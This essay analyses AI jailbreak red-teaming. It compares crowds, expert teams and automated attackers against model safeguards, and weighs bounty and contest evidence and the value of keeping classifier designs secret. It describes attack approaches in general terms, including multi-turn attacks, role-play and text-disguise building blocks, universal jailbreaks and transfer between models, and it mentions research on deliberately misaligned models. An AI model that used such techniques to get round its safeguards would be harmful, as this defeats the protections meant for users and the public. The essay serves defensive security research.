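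The rule also assumes that a confidential technique stays out of attackers' hands, although others may find it independently. The draft partly allows for this by giving full marks to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public. The Amazon technique could qualify for both scores, since Anthropic described it as a routine request and it came from a trusted partner. The draft does not say which rule takes precedence. On the Forum's scale, as Ferreira describes it, a 0 for discovery means that finding the technique takes a great deal of money, special access or specialised infrastructure. Publishing the Amazon technique would raise its discovery score from 2 to 3 and its total from 7 to 8, a much smaller increase than under the draft.

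Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from the systems that security teams use to rank software flaws. In CVSS, the base score does not depend on whether anyone has published the flaw, and scorers adjust for working attack code separately. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw soon. AI developers could likewise keep the Forum's two groups of axes separate, paying researchers according to severity alone and using likelihood only to decide which fix comes first. A researcher who kept a finding confidential would then lose no money by it.

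## Do many attackers find more than a few good ones?

The bounty on Fable 5 turned up no universal jailbreak, and then researchers at a single company found the flaw that took the model offline. These results don't establish that who attacks matters more than how many do, because the two groups were looking for different things and the bounty participants may just have been unlucky. A simple probability calculation shows how much luck could explain.

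### A simple model of a crowd

Suppose that *N* people attack a safeguard independently and that each has the same chance, *p*, of finding a universal jailbreak. One person fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. So the chance that at least one succeeds is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 1%, ten people have about a 10% chance of finding a jailbreak between them, 100 have a 63% chance and 500 have a 99% chance. The first few people each add almost a full percentage point, but the last few add almost nothing because someone else has probably succeeded already.

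Anthropic's two trials of its 2025 classifiers provide numbers for the model. In the public demo, 339 people produced one universal jailbreak, which suggests that *p* was about 0.3%. At that rate, the 183 active participants in the earlier bounty on the prototype would have found none about 58% of the time. The bounty found none, which was the more likely result even if the prototype was as weak as the version people broke.

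The answer changes with the definition of success, because the demo also produced a borderline universal jailbreak, and four entrants passed every question by one means or another:

| Success in the demo means | Successes among 339 people | Estimated *p* | Chance that 183 people would find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak | 1 | 0.3% | 58% |
| The same, counting the borderline case | 2 | 0.6% | 34% |
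| Passing every question | 4 | 1.2% | 11% |

The last row is some evidence that the prototype was harder to break, but an 11% chance is too high to rule out luck.

The same calculation can estimate *p* from a trial's result. If none of 183 people succeed, the largest *p* that would produce this result at least 5% of the time is about 1.6%. One success among 339 people is compatible with any *p* from under 0.01% to about 1.6%. These ranges are nearly the same, and it is hard to predict from either result how a crowd ten times larger would do. If *p* is 0.3%, about 235 people would have an even chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and about 1,000 would have a 95% chance.

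### What the model leaves out

The model treats every participant as equal, but people in the bounty spent an estimated 26 hours each and people in the demo only 11. The demo produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. At that hourly rate, the bounty's 4,720 hours would have produced none about 28% of the time, which is half the figure in the first row of the table. That probability is still much too high to show that the prototype was stronger.

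The two trials also differed in ways that the model can't separate from the attackers' luck, such as the prototype's much stricter blocking and the demo's instant grading. The trials counted participants differently too.

Unequal skill matters much less when anyone can join than when the organiser can pick the attackers. Suppose one person in a hundred has a 30% chance of success and everybody else has none. The average is still 0.3%, and a crowd drawn at random does as well as the model predicts. But there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten skilled attackers succeeds, compared with 3% for ten people chosen at random.

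Shared ideas are a bigger problem for crowds. If fifty people read the same forum and try the same trick, they amount to little more than one attacker. FAR.AI had to deal with this when it counted jailbreaks for its July 2026 leaderboard, because ten variations on one technique reveal less than ten separate techniques. Timm and colleagues corrected for it by measuring how many ingredients each pair of jailbreaks had in common. If every pair overlaps by the same fraction *r*, their correction reduces to:

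*N*(effective) = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

Applying this formula to people is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much attackers' ideas overlap. If any two attackers shared a tenth of their ideas, 100 of them would count as about nine separate attackers, and 1,000 would count as about ten. A developer would then gain far more from adding a few people who think differently than from adding another 900 who think alike. The formula leaves out the possible benefits of sharing ideas, such as one person finishing an attack that another could only start.

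### What software bounties suggest

Software companies have paid outsiders to find flaws for much longer than AI companies have, so they have better data on how the number of researchers affects the number of flaws found. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. The number of valid reports grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers received about 2.1 times as many reports, with no sign of diminishing returns.

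Each researcher's returns within a programme diminished strongly. After a researcher found one flaw, their chance of finding the next fell faster than the rewards rose, so it made sense to move on to a newer programme. In the simplest version of Maillart and colleagues' analysis, each new launch reduced the reports to every existing programme by a little over one a month. They explain the diminishing returns with an older theory of software testing, in which every tester has a particular mix of skills and habits that exposes certain flaws and then no more. They advise companies to put their effort into recruiting newcomers instead of keeping people who have already done well.

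This is the best statistical case for crowds, but it has weaknesses. The data came from records of rewards, so the count probably leaves out researchers who found nothing. If so, each person counted had found at least one flaw, and the number of flaws would rise with the number of people almost automatically. Popular products may also both attract more researchers and contain more flaws. Maillart and colleagues had no data on hours worked, so they couldn't compare 100 people working for a day with five people working for a month.

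How well the comparison between software and AI holds also depends on the kind of jailbreak. Software contains many separate flaws, each worth fixing, so every extra find is useful. Narrow jailbreaks are similar, and the large Gray Swan contest collected tens of thousands of successful attacks. A developer testing for universal jailbreaks mostly wants to know whether one exists, so after somebody finds one, more attackers add little until the developer has fixed it.

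Crowds can also be cheap to hire. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for two web browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 reports on Chrome (about $1,160 each), and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 reports on Firefox ($3,000 each). The reports made up 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. According to Network Computing, the rewards averaged $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, while one developer on a browser security team cost around $500 a day. The researchers estimated that the bounties were between 2 and 100 times more cost-effective than hiring.

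Those figures include the rewards but not the cost of the staff who read and check the reports. The bounties are also cheap partly because participants aren't paid for unsuccessful work. Finifter and colleagues found that most people who earned any reward earned only one, and that bug hunting typically paid less than a full-time job. Anthropic's payments also come to only about $20 per estimated hour in the bounty and $15 in the demo, rates few experienced security consultants would accept.

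Without direction, outside attackers also look wherever they like. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi et al., 2023), a study of Firefox and Chromium (the open-source project behind Chrome), recommends steering outside hunters towards the kinds of flaw that attackers are likely to exploit. Anthropic's list of target questions does some of this steering, but misses whatever isn't on the list.

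Other evidence suggests that a small part of any crowd finds most of the flaws. Dice's *Bug Bounties* describes an MIT paper which argues that most participants lack the skill to find serious flaws and that a few elite hackers find them. HackerOne saw a similar divide in a ten-day AI contest it ran with the training company Hack The Box. Bozdemir and Bertollo's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* reports that 504 people registered and 217 took part. Of those who took part, 98% completed the introductory task, but only 34% completed the last one, which required several steps. About a third solved all eleven challenges, many others solved very few, and fewer people were in between.

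This helps to explain how both views can be right. A third of the players could finish the contest, so a company that could identify them in advance would have had little use for the rest. Contests are one way to identify such people. Valen Tagliabue, for example, worked with Anthropic after beating its public demo. However, a contest that a third of its players can finish is weak evidence about the much rarer people who can break a strong safeguard.

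### How much a small expert team can do

The UK's AI Security Institute has the longest public record of a small team attacking commercial safeguards. Xander Davies, who works on its safeguard tests, gave some figures in a talk to other researchers. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, measured difficulty by how long his team needed to find a universal jailbreak:

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
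|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| The same model, by type of harm | 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Latest models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The team had broken every model it had tried. Its times of a few hours can't reliably show how much advantage experts have over the public crowd that needed 3,700 hours to find one universal jailbreak in Anthropic's demo, because the systems were different and the institute's times leave out the two years the team had spent building its methods. Davies calls the institute's measure "pretty rough", and he does not say how many people worked on each attack or what access they had. In the ten-minute case, the team was fast partly because it used a public attack that it already knew about.

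Davies credits the improvement to companies' investment in particular safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break. He also expects attackers to develop more sophisticated methods as defences improve. If he is right, experts will need more and more hours to break the strongest systems, and casual participants will find it even harder than they do now. Anthropic's two-stage classifier system fits this pattern, since only experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it.

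Some reports confuse the work of the institute's experts with that of a crowd. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* credits the institute with 1.8 million attempts to break models' safeguards, but that number matches the attempts in the public contest it ran with Gray Swan and doesn't measure what its own staff did.

FAR.AI's leaderboard allows a cleaner comparison, because a random search and an expert used the same toolkit against the same models. The toolkit contained 67 building blocks, such as role-play settings and ways of disguising text. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer wrote 500 by hand:

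| Model | Random combinations that were universal jailbreaks | Expert's combinations that were universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (2%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Each of the expert's attempts was about 12 times as likely to work on Grok as a random-search attempt, and 26 times as likely on Gemini. But the expert broke only the models that random search had already broken. The two methods also succeeded on much the same types of harm, and Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made attacks more effective on weak points that random search had already exposed. Expertise was therefore very useful for finding many working jailbreaks, but random search was enough to show whether each of the four models' safeguards had a hole.

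These zeros, like the one in Anthropic's bounty, don't prove that no universal jailbreak exists. With no success in 1,000 random tries, up to about 0.3% of the toolkit's combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues use this bound to estimate that finding one for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000. The bound covers only attacks the toolkit can build.

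*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 as the cost of a universal jailbreak that gets help with cyberattacks from Grok 4.5. The full report gives an estimate of $206 for an attacker who tests candidates one by one until one proves reliable. The lower figure appears to divide the total spending by the number of jailbreaks found, which understates the cost for an attacker who needs only one. Both figures include the price of queries but not the red-teamer's wages or the work of building the toolkit, so they don't show that an expert costs less than a crowd.

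Small teams also face deadlines that hobbyists don't. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, and that larger tests are becoming too expensive to run. A team that needs seven hours per jailbreak can still find one in a few days, but it has less time to check every kind of harm.

### People against automated attackers

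In 2024, people clearly did better than the automated attacks then available. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers attacked four defended versions of a small open model, using 240 harmful requests. A tester had 30 minutes to get a request answered. If that attempt only partly worked, or a reviewer rejected the result, another tester started from scratch, with at most three testers per request. The testers used an ordinary chat window and could not see inside the model.

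Li and colleagues compared these results with six automated attacks, two of which could use the model's internal workings. They counted the automated attacks as successful on a request if any of the six got it answered. On the three defences where they ran both human and automated attacks, people's success rate was still 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher, and their successful attacks took an average of 13 to 17 minutes. On the fourth defence, Gray Swan's Cygnet, people succeeded 70.4% of the time, although its designers had reported that earlier automated attacks never worked. That comparison is looser because the automated results came from a different test.

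The study is good evidence of what small expert teams can do, since at most three people worked on each request and most of them had tested at least three leading models before. It is weaker evidence that people outperform automated attacks in general. The automated attacks sent a single message, while 92% of the successful human attacks needed more than one turn. Li and colleagues left out the one automated multi-turn attack that closely matched their set-up because its code was not yet public. Much of the gap may therefore come from the extra turns rather than from human ingenuity, and Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing human and automated attacks.

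Li and colleagues also tested a model from which developers had tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge. Testers without technical experience in biosecurity found 30 minutes too short, so they removed the time limit and stopped after 240 hours in total. People recovered the answers at a rate about 26 percentage points higher than the six automated attacks combined, but did worse than they had on the ordinary requests. Li and colleagues suspect attackers need subject knowledge to extract highly technical information. Even a large crowd of skilled jailbreakers could lack that knowledge.

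By 2026 automated attackers could hold a conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes Cisco's tests of 15 closed models, with about 30,000 single messages and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. The success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single messages to 73% over several turns. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 it rose from a few per cent to nearly 25%, and against Claude models from the low single digits to between 11% and 16%. Amazon's three models, however, resisted multi-turn attacks better than single messages.

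Cisco's results suggest that machines now do part of what made human attackers effective in 2024, but the article describes no human attackers to compare them with. The 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automated search on attacks that plant text for an AI agent to read. The best individual did only slightly better than one run of the search, and the crowd's lead came from adding up hundreds of people's attempts.

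Automated attackers also depend on automated graders. When FAR.AI staff checked 600 responses by hand, the three automatic graders had missed 24% of the real successes, and 33% of those on biology. An automated search may abandon a promising attack if the grader misses its success. People can also miss successes, especially outside their own field, but Li and colleagues' testers had reviewers to catch some of their mistakes.

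### Does automation replace the crowd?

Automation lets one person do much of what a crowd does by repetition. FAR.AI's 67 building blocks allow more than 100 million valid combinations, which software can sample automatically. In the model above, this is like raising *N* with little effort. But every combination draws on the same 67 ideas, so the effective number of attackers grows far more slowly than the number of attempts, and sampling can't find an attack that requires an idea outside that set.

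Timm and colleagues came up with only a few of the 67 ideas themselves. They collected the rest from published research, shared code, social media, forums and chat servers. They usually adapted these ideas instead of copying them, because companies tend to block the exact wording of widely shared prompts. The expert who beat random search by a factor of 12 or more was therefore choosing mostly among techniques that many other people had invented and tested.

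Gray Swan has built a business on this division of labour. Gray Swan (2026) says that it uses contests among more than 23,000 red-teamers to identify new techniques, turns them into standard tests and combines those with automated attacks. In the resulting tracker, planted instructions worked against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in its crowd, and it does not report how many of the successful attacks began with a person and how many with a machine. Its 2025 contest is better evidence, because attacks that people wrote for it also worked on other models when the organisers replayed them.

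Automated attacks that adapt to the target may eventually need fewer ideas from people. The leaderboard left them out, but Timm and colleagues say such methods can work especially well on the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Davies and other researchers published one in 2026. If these methods keep improving, the crowd's advantage on the strongest safeguards could shrink to the cases that need an unusual idea or specialist knowledge. Nobody has yet tested a crowd, a small expert team and an adaptive search on the same safeguard with equal hours and budgets, which would show how much each adds.

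## Does robustness research depend on outsiders more than other AI safety research does?

Even if small expert teams can do much of what crowds do, robustness research might still need outsiders more than other AI safety research does. Outsiders contribute to every part of the field, so the comparison depends on why they are useful. Five features make a research area suit many people who work without coordination, as hobbyists and bounty participants do:

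- **Success is cheap to verify.** An organiser can accept work from strangers if anyone can quickly check whether it succeeded.
- **Ordinary access is enough.** Anyone who can use the public product can take part.
- **The work splits into independent attempts.** People can start alone and don't have to wait for anyone else's results.
- **Varied approaches matter.** Someone with an unusual background may succeed where a specialist is stuck.
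- **The failure comes from an opponent whom the builder cannot fully imitate.** A company can rehearse only the attacks its staff think of, and real attackers will think of others.

Outsiders can easily help with robustness research because attacks are easy to check, require only ordinary access to the system, and can be tried independently. But a company could also hire people to do this work. Outsiders' varied approaches and their similarity to real attackers are better reasons to think a company needs them, because it wouldn't get either by hiring more people like its existing staff.

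### How robustness research scores

The search for jailbreaks has all five features, with some exceptions. A model that gives a forbidden answer has visibly failed, although laypeople and automatic graders sometimes misjudge technical answers. Nobody can easily verify that a safeguard has no jailbreak.

Outsiders can usually find a failure with ordinary access. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), a paper on how countries could cooperate on AI, notes that researchers can develop red-teaming methods with access to a model's API, the interface through which programmers send it requests. Outsiders' attempts are also independent, since entrants in a contest like Gray Swan's need no shared plan. Variety helps too, as the hobbyists from other fields have shown. Real attackers have their own motives, knowledge and patience, which a company's staff can only guess at.

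Outsiders in this area mostly need permission to test and a model that stays the same while they do it. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) asks companies to keep model versions clear and stable and to offer safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith. If versions aren't stable, a company can change a model before a second researcher has checked the first one's result.

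### How the other areas score

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal numbers to work out what it is doing. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes a project in which Templeton and colleagues found where a medium-sized model stored concepts such as "deception" and "unsafe code". Turning these concepts up or down changed the model's behaviour, which is a partial check on the explanation. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their results showed only that the approach might plausibly become useful for safety. Outsiders need a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to do this work, and most leading companies keep the weights of their best models private. Outsiders can often use smaller open models instead, and Delaney and colleagues think this may make the work particularly suitable for academia. Interpretability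 researchers rarely face an opponent, since most of the models they study don't conceal anything.

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check unaided. In one proposed method, debate, two AI systems criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge. Researchers usually test such methods on stand-ins for the real problem, for example by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. They can check the results when they already know the right answers, but they can't easily tell whether the method would work on a system that knows more than any human. Outsiders need computing power to train models and sometimes people to act as judges, so few can work alone. A model that learns to fool its supervisor is a kind of opponent, but developers can train one themselves.

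Other researchers deliberately build misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, to test whether safety methods would catch or correct them. They can see whether the bad behaviour survives, but they can't be sure that a model which became misaligned by accident would behave the same way. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access for outsiders. Black-box access means sending requests and reading answers, grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access includes everything, even the ability to retrain the model. Black-box access is enough for outsiders to look for bad behaviour in a commercial model, but they must be able to retrain the model to build a misaligned version. The threat studied here is the model itself, which the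 developer can copy, inspect and retrain, though a more capable future model might still surprise its developer.

Theoretical alignment researchers use mathematics and philosophy to describe things like agency and decision-making, hoping to predict how very capable AI systems would behave. They can work without any AI model, so outsiders mainly need a salary and informed readers. A competent reader can check a proof, but it may take years to learn whether its assumptions fit real AI systems. Trying a variety of approaches matters because nobody knows which will work, though ideas in this area build on one another more than jailbreak attempts do.

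| Research area | Success cheap to verify | Ordinary access enough | Independent attempts | Varied approaches matter | Opponent the builder can't fully imitate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Yes for a failure, no for its absence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability | Partly | No, but open models often do | Partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Scalable oversight | Only on stand-in tasks | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
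| Experiments on misaligned models | Partly | Only for observing behaviour | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Theoretical alignment | Yes for a proof, no for its relevance | Yes, no model needed | Partly | Yes | No |

These scores are judgements, and some could reasonably be a step higher or lower. Robustness still suits uncoordinated outsiders best. But the table measures only how well each area suits uncoordinated outsiders, and an area that suits them badly may still depend entirely on outsiders if companies neglect it.

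### The argument that in-house testing is not enough

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper with 34 authors from fields including machine learning, law and security, makes a general case for outside testers. Two of the 34, Longpre and Appel, summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They distinguish a company's own staff, its contractors, and independent researchers with no contract, and argue that companies should work closely with the independent researchers as well as the contractors.

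They argue that companies try hard to fix flaws but, without regular reports from users, will miss important ones and fix others more slowly. Outside researchers who find a flaw often have no legal protection and no clear place to report it, so many say nothing, or tell only one company when the flaw affects several. Since flaws often transfer between similar systems, one unreported flaw can leave many products exposed.

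There is good evidence that attacks transfer between models, though unevenly. Longpre and Appel cite the 2023 attack by Zou and colleagues, which transferred much better to GPT-3.5 than to Claude 2. Transfer also weakens the case for having many outsiders, because if one finding can help several companies fix their products, a few skilled people may be enough to serve them all.

Longpre and Appel's argument also applies beyond robustness. Their examples of harm include bad mental health advice and sexual images made without consent, and they want bounties to cover trustworthiness as well as security. If they are right, companies need outsiders to evaluate AI systems in general, but that doesn't show that robustness research needs them more than other safety research does.

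Their summary also doesn't count the flaws that outsiders found and companies had missed. The robustness record partly fills that gap with the twelve teams that accepted Tramèr and colleagues' attacks in 2020 and the universal jailbreak that Anthropic paid for in 2025. No similar list exists for the other four areas, partly because a missed flaw is much harder to define there. For example, a theory can turn out to be irrelevant without a dated, public failure.

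The argument that robustness research depends more on outsiders has to rest on the fact that it involves an opponent. When a company's interpretability team makes a mistake, colleagues with the same tools can in principle correct it, but a red team's colleagues are likely to share its blind spots about what strangers will try. Anthropic's public demo is the best evidence for this, because the company's tests had missed attacks built from well-known methods. The 2020 results are weaker evidence, since the people who designed the defences already had the tools that broke them.

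### Who publishes the research?

If robustness research depended more on outsiders, people outside AI companies should publish a larger share of it than of other safety research. The available counts divide papers by author or by area, but not by both.

Universities publish more AI safety papers than companies, but companies' papers are cited more. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted safety and reliability papers about generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Six American universities had authors on 795 of them, and five companies had authors on 383. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. ETO's *AI safety*, a broader count by a Georgetown University research group, credits Carnegie Mellon University with 646 articles from 2019 to 2024 and Microsoft with 326.

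The table compares two counts of AI safety papers by research area. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to sort 2,328 safety papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. The table combines some of the post's categories to match those of Delaney and colleagues as closely as possible.

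| Area | Papers from three companies | Conference papers from anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, red-teaming and safeguards | 10 (13%) | 783 (34%) |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | 657 (28%) |
| Human feedback, alignment training and oversight | 31 (39%) | 621 (27%) |
| Deliberately misaligned models | 1 (1%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| Agent foundations, a branch of theory | No category | 27 (1%) |

Robustness makes up a much larger share of the conference papers than of the company papers, as one would expect if outsiders did more of it. The gap would remain even if all nine of the companies' papers on safety evaluations counted as red-teaming, since the company share would rise only to 24%.

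There are other explanations, though. About 91% of the conference papers date from 2024 or later, when jailbreaks had become a popular subject, but the company count ends in July 2024. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may be especially likely to withhold robustness research because it could help attackers, so a low count of company papers might reflect unpublished work as much as a lack of work.

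The conference data give only a minimum for the share of papers written by outsiders. Google DeepMind had an author on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, so the three companies contributed to at most 232 papers. Even if all of those were about robustness, roughly 550 of the 783 robustness papers (70%) would have had no author from these companies. The same calculation gives at least 65% for interpretability and 63% for human feedback, alignment training and oversight. Outsiders wrote most of the conference papers in all three areas, but these minimums are too rough to show which area depends on outsiders most.

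Staff numbers don't settle the question either. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that 620 people worked full-time at technical AI safety organisations in September 2025. But it puts each organisation in one category, so all 40 people it counts at Anthropic appear under interpretability. It also groups robustness with other subjects in a miscellaneous category. An academic commenter objected that it misses many people who work on safety in universities.

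Paper counts may be the wrong measure, because one paper can matter more than fifty others. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. He added that research outside the companies looked competitive overall and had probably done more for safety in particular. He was giving an informed opinion about the whole field and did not judge robustness separately.

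The compilers of the conference data have published their files, so someone could get a better answer by comparing how often each company's authors appear in each area. This would still leave out unpublished company work and the hobbyists and bounty participants who find jailbreaks without writing papers.

### Reasons to doubt that robustness is special

A company's own staff can learn more from each attempt than an outsider can. Suppose a classifier blocks any request it scores above 50 out of 100, and rewording a request lowers its score from 95 to 55. An outsider sees two blocks and may give up, while staff can see that the second attempt nearly worked. Staff can also compare a jailbreak's answers with those of an unguarded copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues report that red-teaming with access to a model's internals gives more reliable results than black-box requests alone.

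Outsiders can therefore find failures with ordinary access, but inefficiently. This is a reason to expect insiders to find more failures per hour, but it is weaker evidence about which failures each group will find.

Governments can also test privately, which reduces the need for a public crowd. The UK's AI Security Institute has broken every system it tried, with a small staff. But these testers also depend on the developer for access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers still decide what access outsiders get to leading systems, and it is often only black-box access. Charnock and colleagues note that the institute and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, though some outside evaluations last more than 20 working days. Government testers are outsiders too, so if they replaced the crowd, robustness research would still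 depend on people whom the developer doesn't employ.

Outsiders also do more research on finding failures than on fixing them. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI and found only four on moderation and filtering practices. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, from Arb Research, lists 57 pieces of work under red-teaming and 6 under safeguards such as classifiers and monitors. That comparison exaggerates the imbalance because the review leaves out work on misuse, which most such safeguards are mainly meant to prevent. The conference count is more even, with 286 papers on red-teaming and 199 on safeguards.

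Outsiders design defences, but they can't install them in a commercial product. Only Anthropic, for example, could retrain Fable 5's classifiers after the Amazon report. Outsiders need the company to fix the flaws they find, but this doesn't show that the company could have found those flaws without them.

Other kinds of research may depend on outsiders as much as robustness research does. According to Strauss and colleagues, only academics still pay attention to research on ethics and bias in generative AI. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 248 sources that evaluated models' social effects after release. Of these, 211 (85%) came only from outside researchers and 17 came only from the models' developers. Companies may do more of this work privately, but the public record relies heavily on outsiders.

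Theoretical alignment may depend on outsiders more than any other area of AI safety research. The 2025 staff estimate lists four active groups under agent foundations or theory, with about 12 people in total, and none is part of an AI company. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on controlling untrusted AI systems and only one on deliberately misaligned models. They concluded that research on misaligned models might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, charities or universities. Their data is two years old, and companies may have changed their priorities since.

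In these areas, a handful of outsiders do much of the work because companies have little incentive to do it. A company could end that dependence by hiring a theory team, but expanding its red team would not give it the perspective of people who don't work there.

### Numbers and independence

The word "outsiders" combines two things that research might need. One is independence, meaning that the people testing a claim did not make it and don't answer to whoever did. The other is having many people test the claim, whoever employs them.

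The academic attacks on published defences are good evidence that robustness research needs independent attackers. The evidence that it needs many of them is weaker, since extra attackers add little when they have the same ideas. But no one knows in advance who will find a rare jailbreak, and inviting many people to try is one way to reach those who can.

Other areas of AI safety research need independence for much the same reason. Delaney and colleagues note that a company has an incentive to design safety evaluations its models can pass. Hiring a contractor only partly solves this, because contractors may be lenient with a company that can replace them, as financial auditors sometimes have been. This is as true of tests for misalignment as of tests of safeguards. A dozen well-informed people with white-box access and no stake in the result could do much of this testing, which a thousand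 people with ordinary accounts probably could not.

The case for needing many people is therefore stronger for robustness research than for any of the other four areas, though it rests more on the features of the work than on measured results. The case for needing independent people is not clearly stronger for robustness research than for experiments on misaligned models.

How well robustness research suits crowds also depends on whether companies keep selling their strongest models to the public. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay on the gap between what company staff and outsiders can use, warns that this gap may grow. A wider gap would limit outside robustness research, as already happens with Claude Mythos 5, whose safeguards most outsiders cannot attack at all.

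## What changes when the defence is secret?

Outsiders who attack a commercial safeguard lack access to the strongest models, and developers also keep parts of the safeguard secret. This secrecy slows down honest testers as well as criminals. Computer security specialists were arguing about whether such secrecy makes a system safer long before chatbots existed.

### Few secrets, easily replaced

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military codes. One was that a system must not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). Only the key, a secret that users can easily change, should protect the message. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Modern encryption follows this rule. Anyone can study RSA, a standard method for encrypting Internet traffic, and each user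 keeps only a private key secret. People trust RSA largely because years of attacks on the public method have failed.

Petitcolas concludes that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace. Petitcolas also notes that Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require anyone to publish a method, because the designer only has to assume that the enemy knows it. A company can therefore keep a classifier's design private and still follow the principle, provided the classifier would hold up if the design leaked.

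The closest equivalent to an encryption key in an AI safeguard is a classifier's weights, which the developer can replace by retraining. A new key makes everything an attacker knew about the old one useless, but a retrained classifier may keep many of the old weaknesses because it learned from similar examples.

### When openness helps both sides equally

In 2002, supporters of open-source software said that publishing code made it safer because users could find and fix the flaws, while companies that sold closed software said that publishing helped attackers. Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that under ideal conditions the two effects cancel out.

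Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, started from a pattern in large programs. Testers find the obvious flaws first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the chance that the next hour of attack exposes a flaw is roughly:

*E* ≈ *K* / *t*

Here *K* depends on how good the program was to begin with. Suppose the company hides the code, which makes every flaw λ times harder to find. An attacker then achieves 1/λ as much per hour, which divides *E* by λ. But if the company's testers also worked without the code, their *t* hours achieved only as much as *t*/λ hours with it, so they left more flaws behind, which multiplies *E* by λ. The two effects cancel, so *E* is *K*/*t* again. If hiding the code made flaws seven times harder to find, 10,000 hours of testing would achieve only as much as about 1,430 hours with the code, and an attacker would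 still need about 10,000 hours to find a flaw.

Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, recalls that some people took the equivalence as a claim that open systems are never better in practice. He had meant it as a starting point for studying when the two differ.

AI companies upset it in an obvious way, because their own staff can see the whole safeguard and attackers can't. Anderson considered a similar case, in which staff test a program with the code and outsiders then test it without. He expected tens of thousands of outside testers to swamp the staff's head start, but safeguards get far less outside testing than that. If staff spend *S* hours with a full view and honest outsiders spend *H* hours, his formula can be extended to:

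- Secret design: *E* ≈ *K* / (λ*S* + *H*)
- Open design: *E* ≈ *K* / (*S* + *H*)

Bounty participants spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its launch. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff spent 10,000 hours and that secrecy makes flaws ten times harder to find. An attacker would then need about nine times as long to break the secret design as the open one. An open design would need 91,000 hours of honest outside testing to do as well, about 25 times as much as Anthropic's public demo attracted, which is a good argument for secrecy.

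However, this depends heavily on λ. If secrecy made flaws only 1.25 times harder to find, 3,500 hours would be enough, slightly less than the demo attracted. Nobody has published a measurement of λ for a commercial classifier. The closest evidence is the research defence MELON, which Nasr and colleagues beat only somewhat more often when their attack used knowledge of its design. That suggests secrecy gives a small advantage, although a success rate doesn't measure how long it takes to find a flaw.

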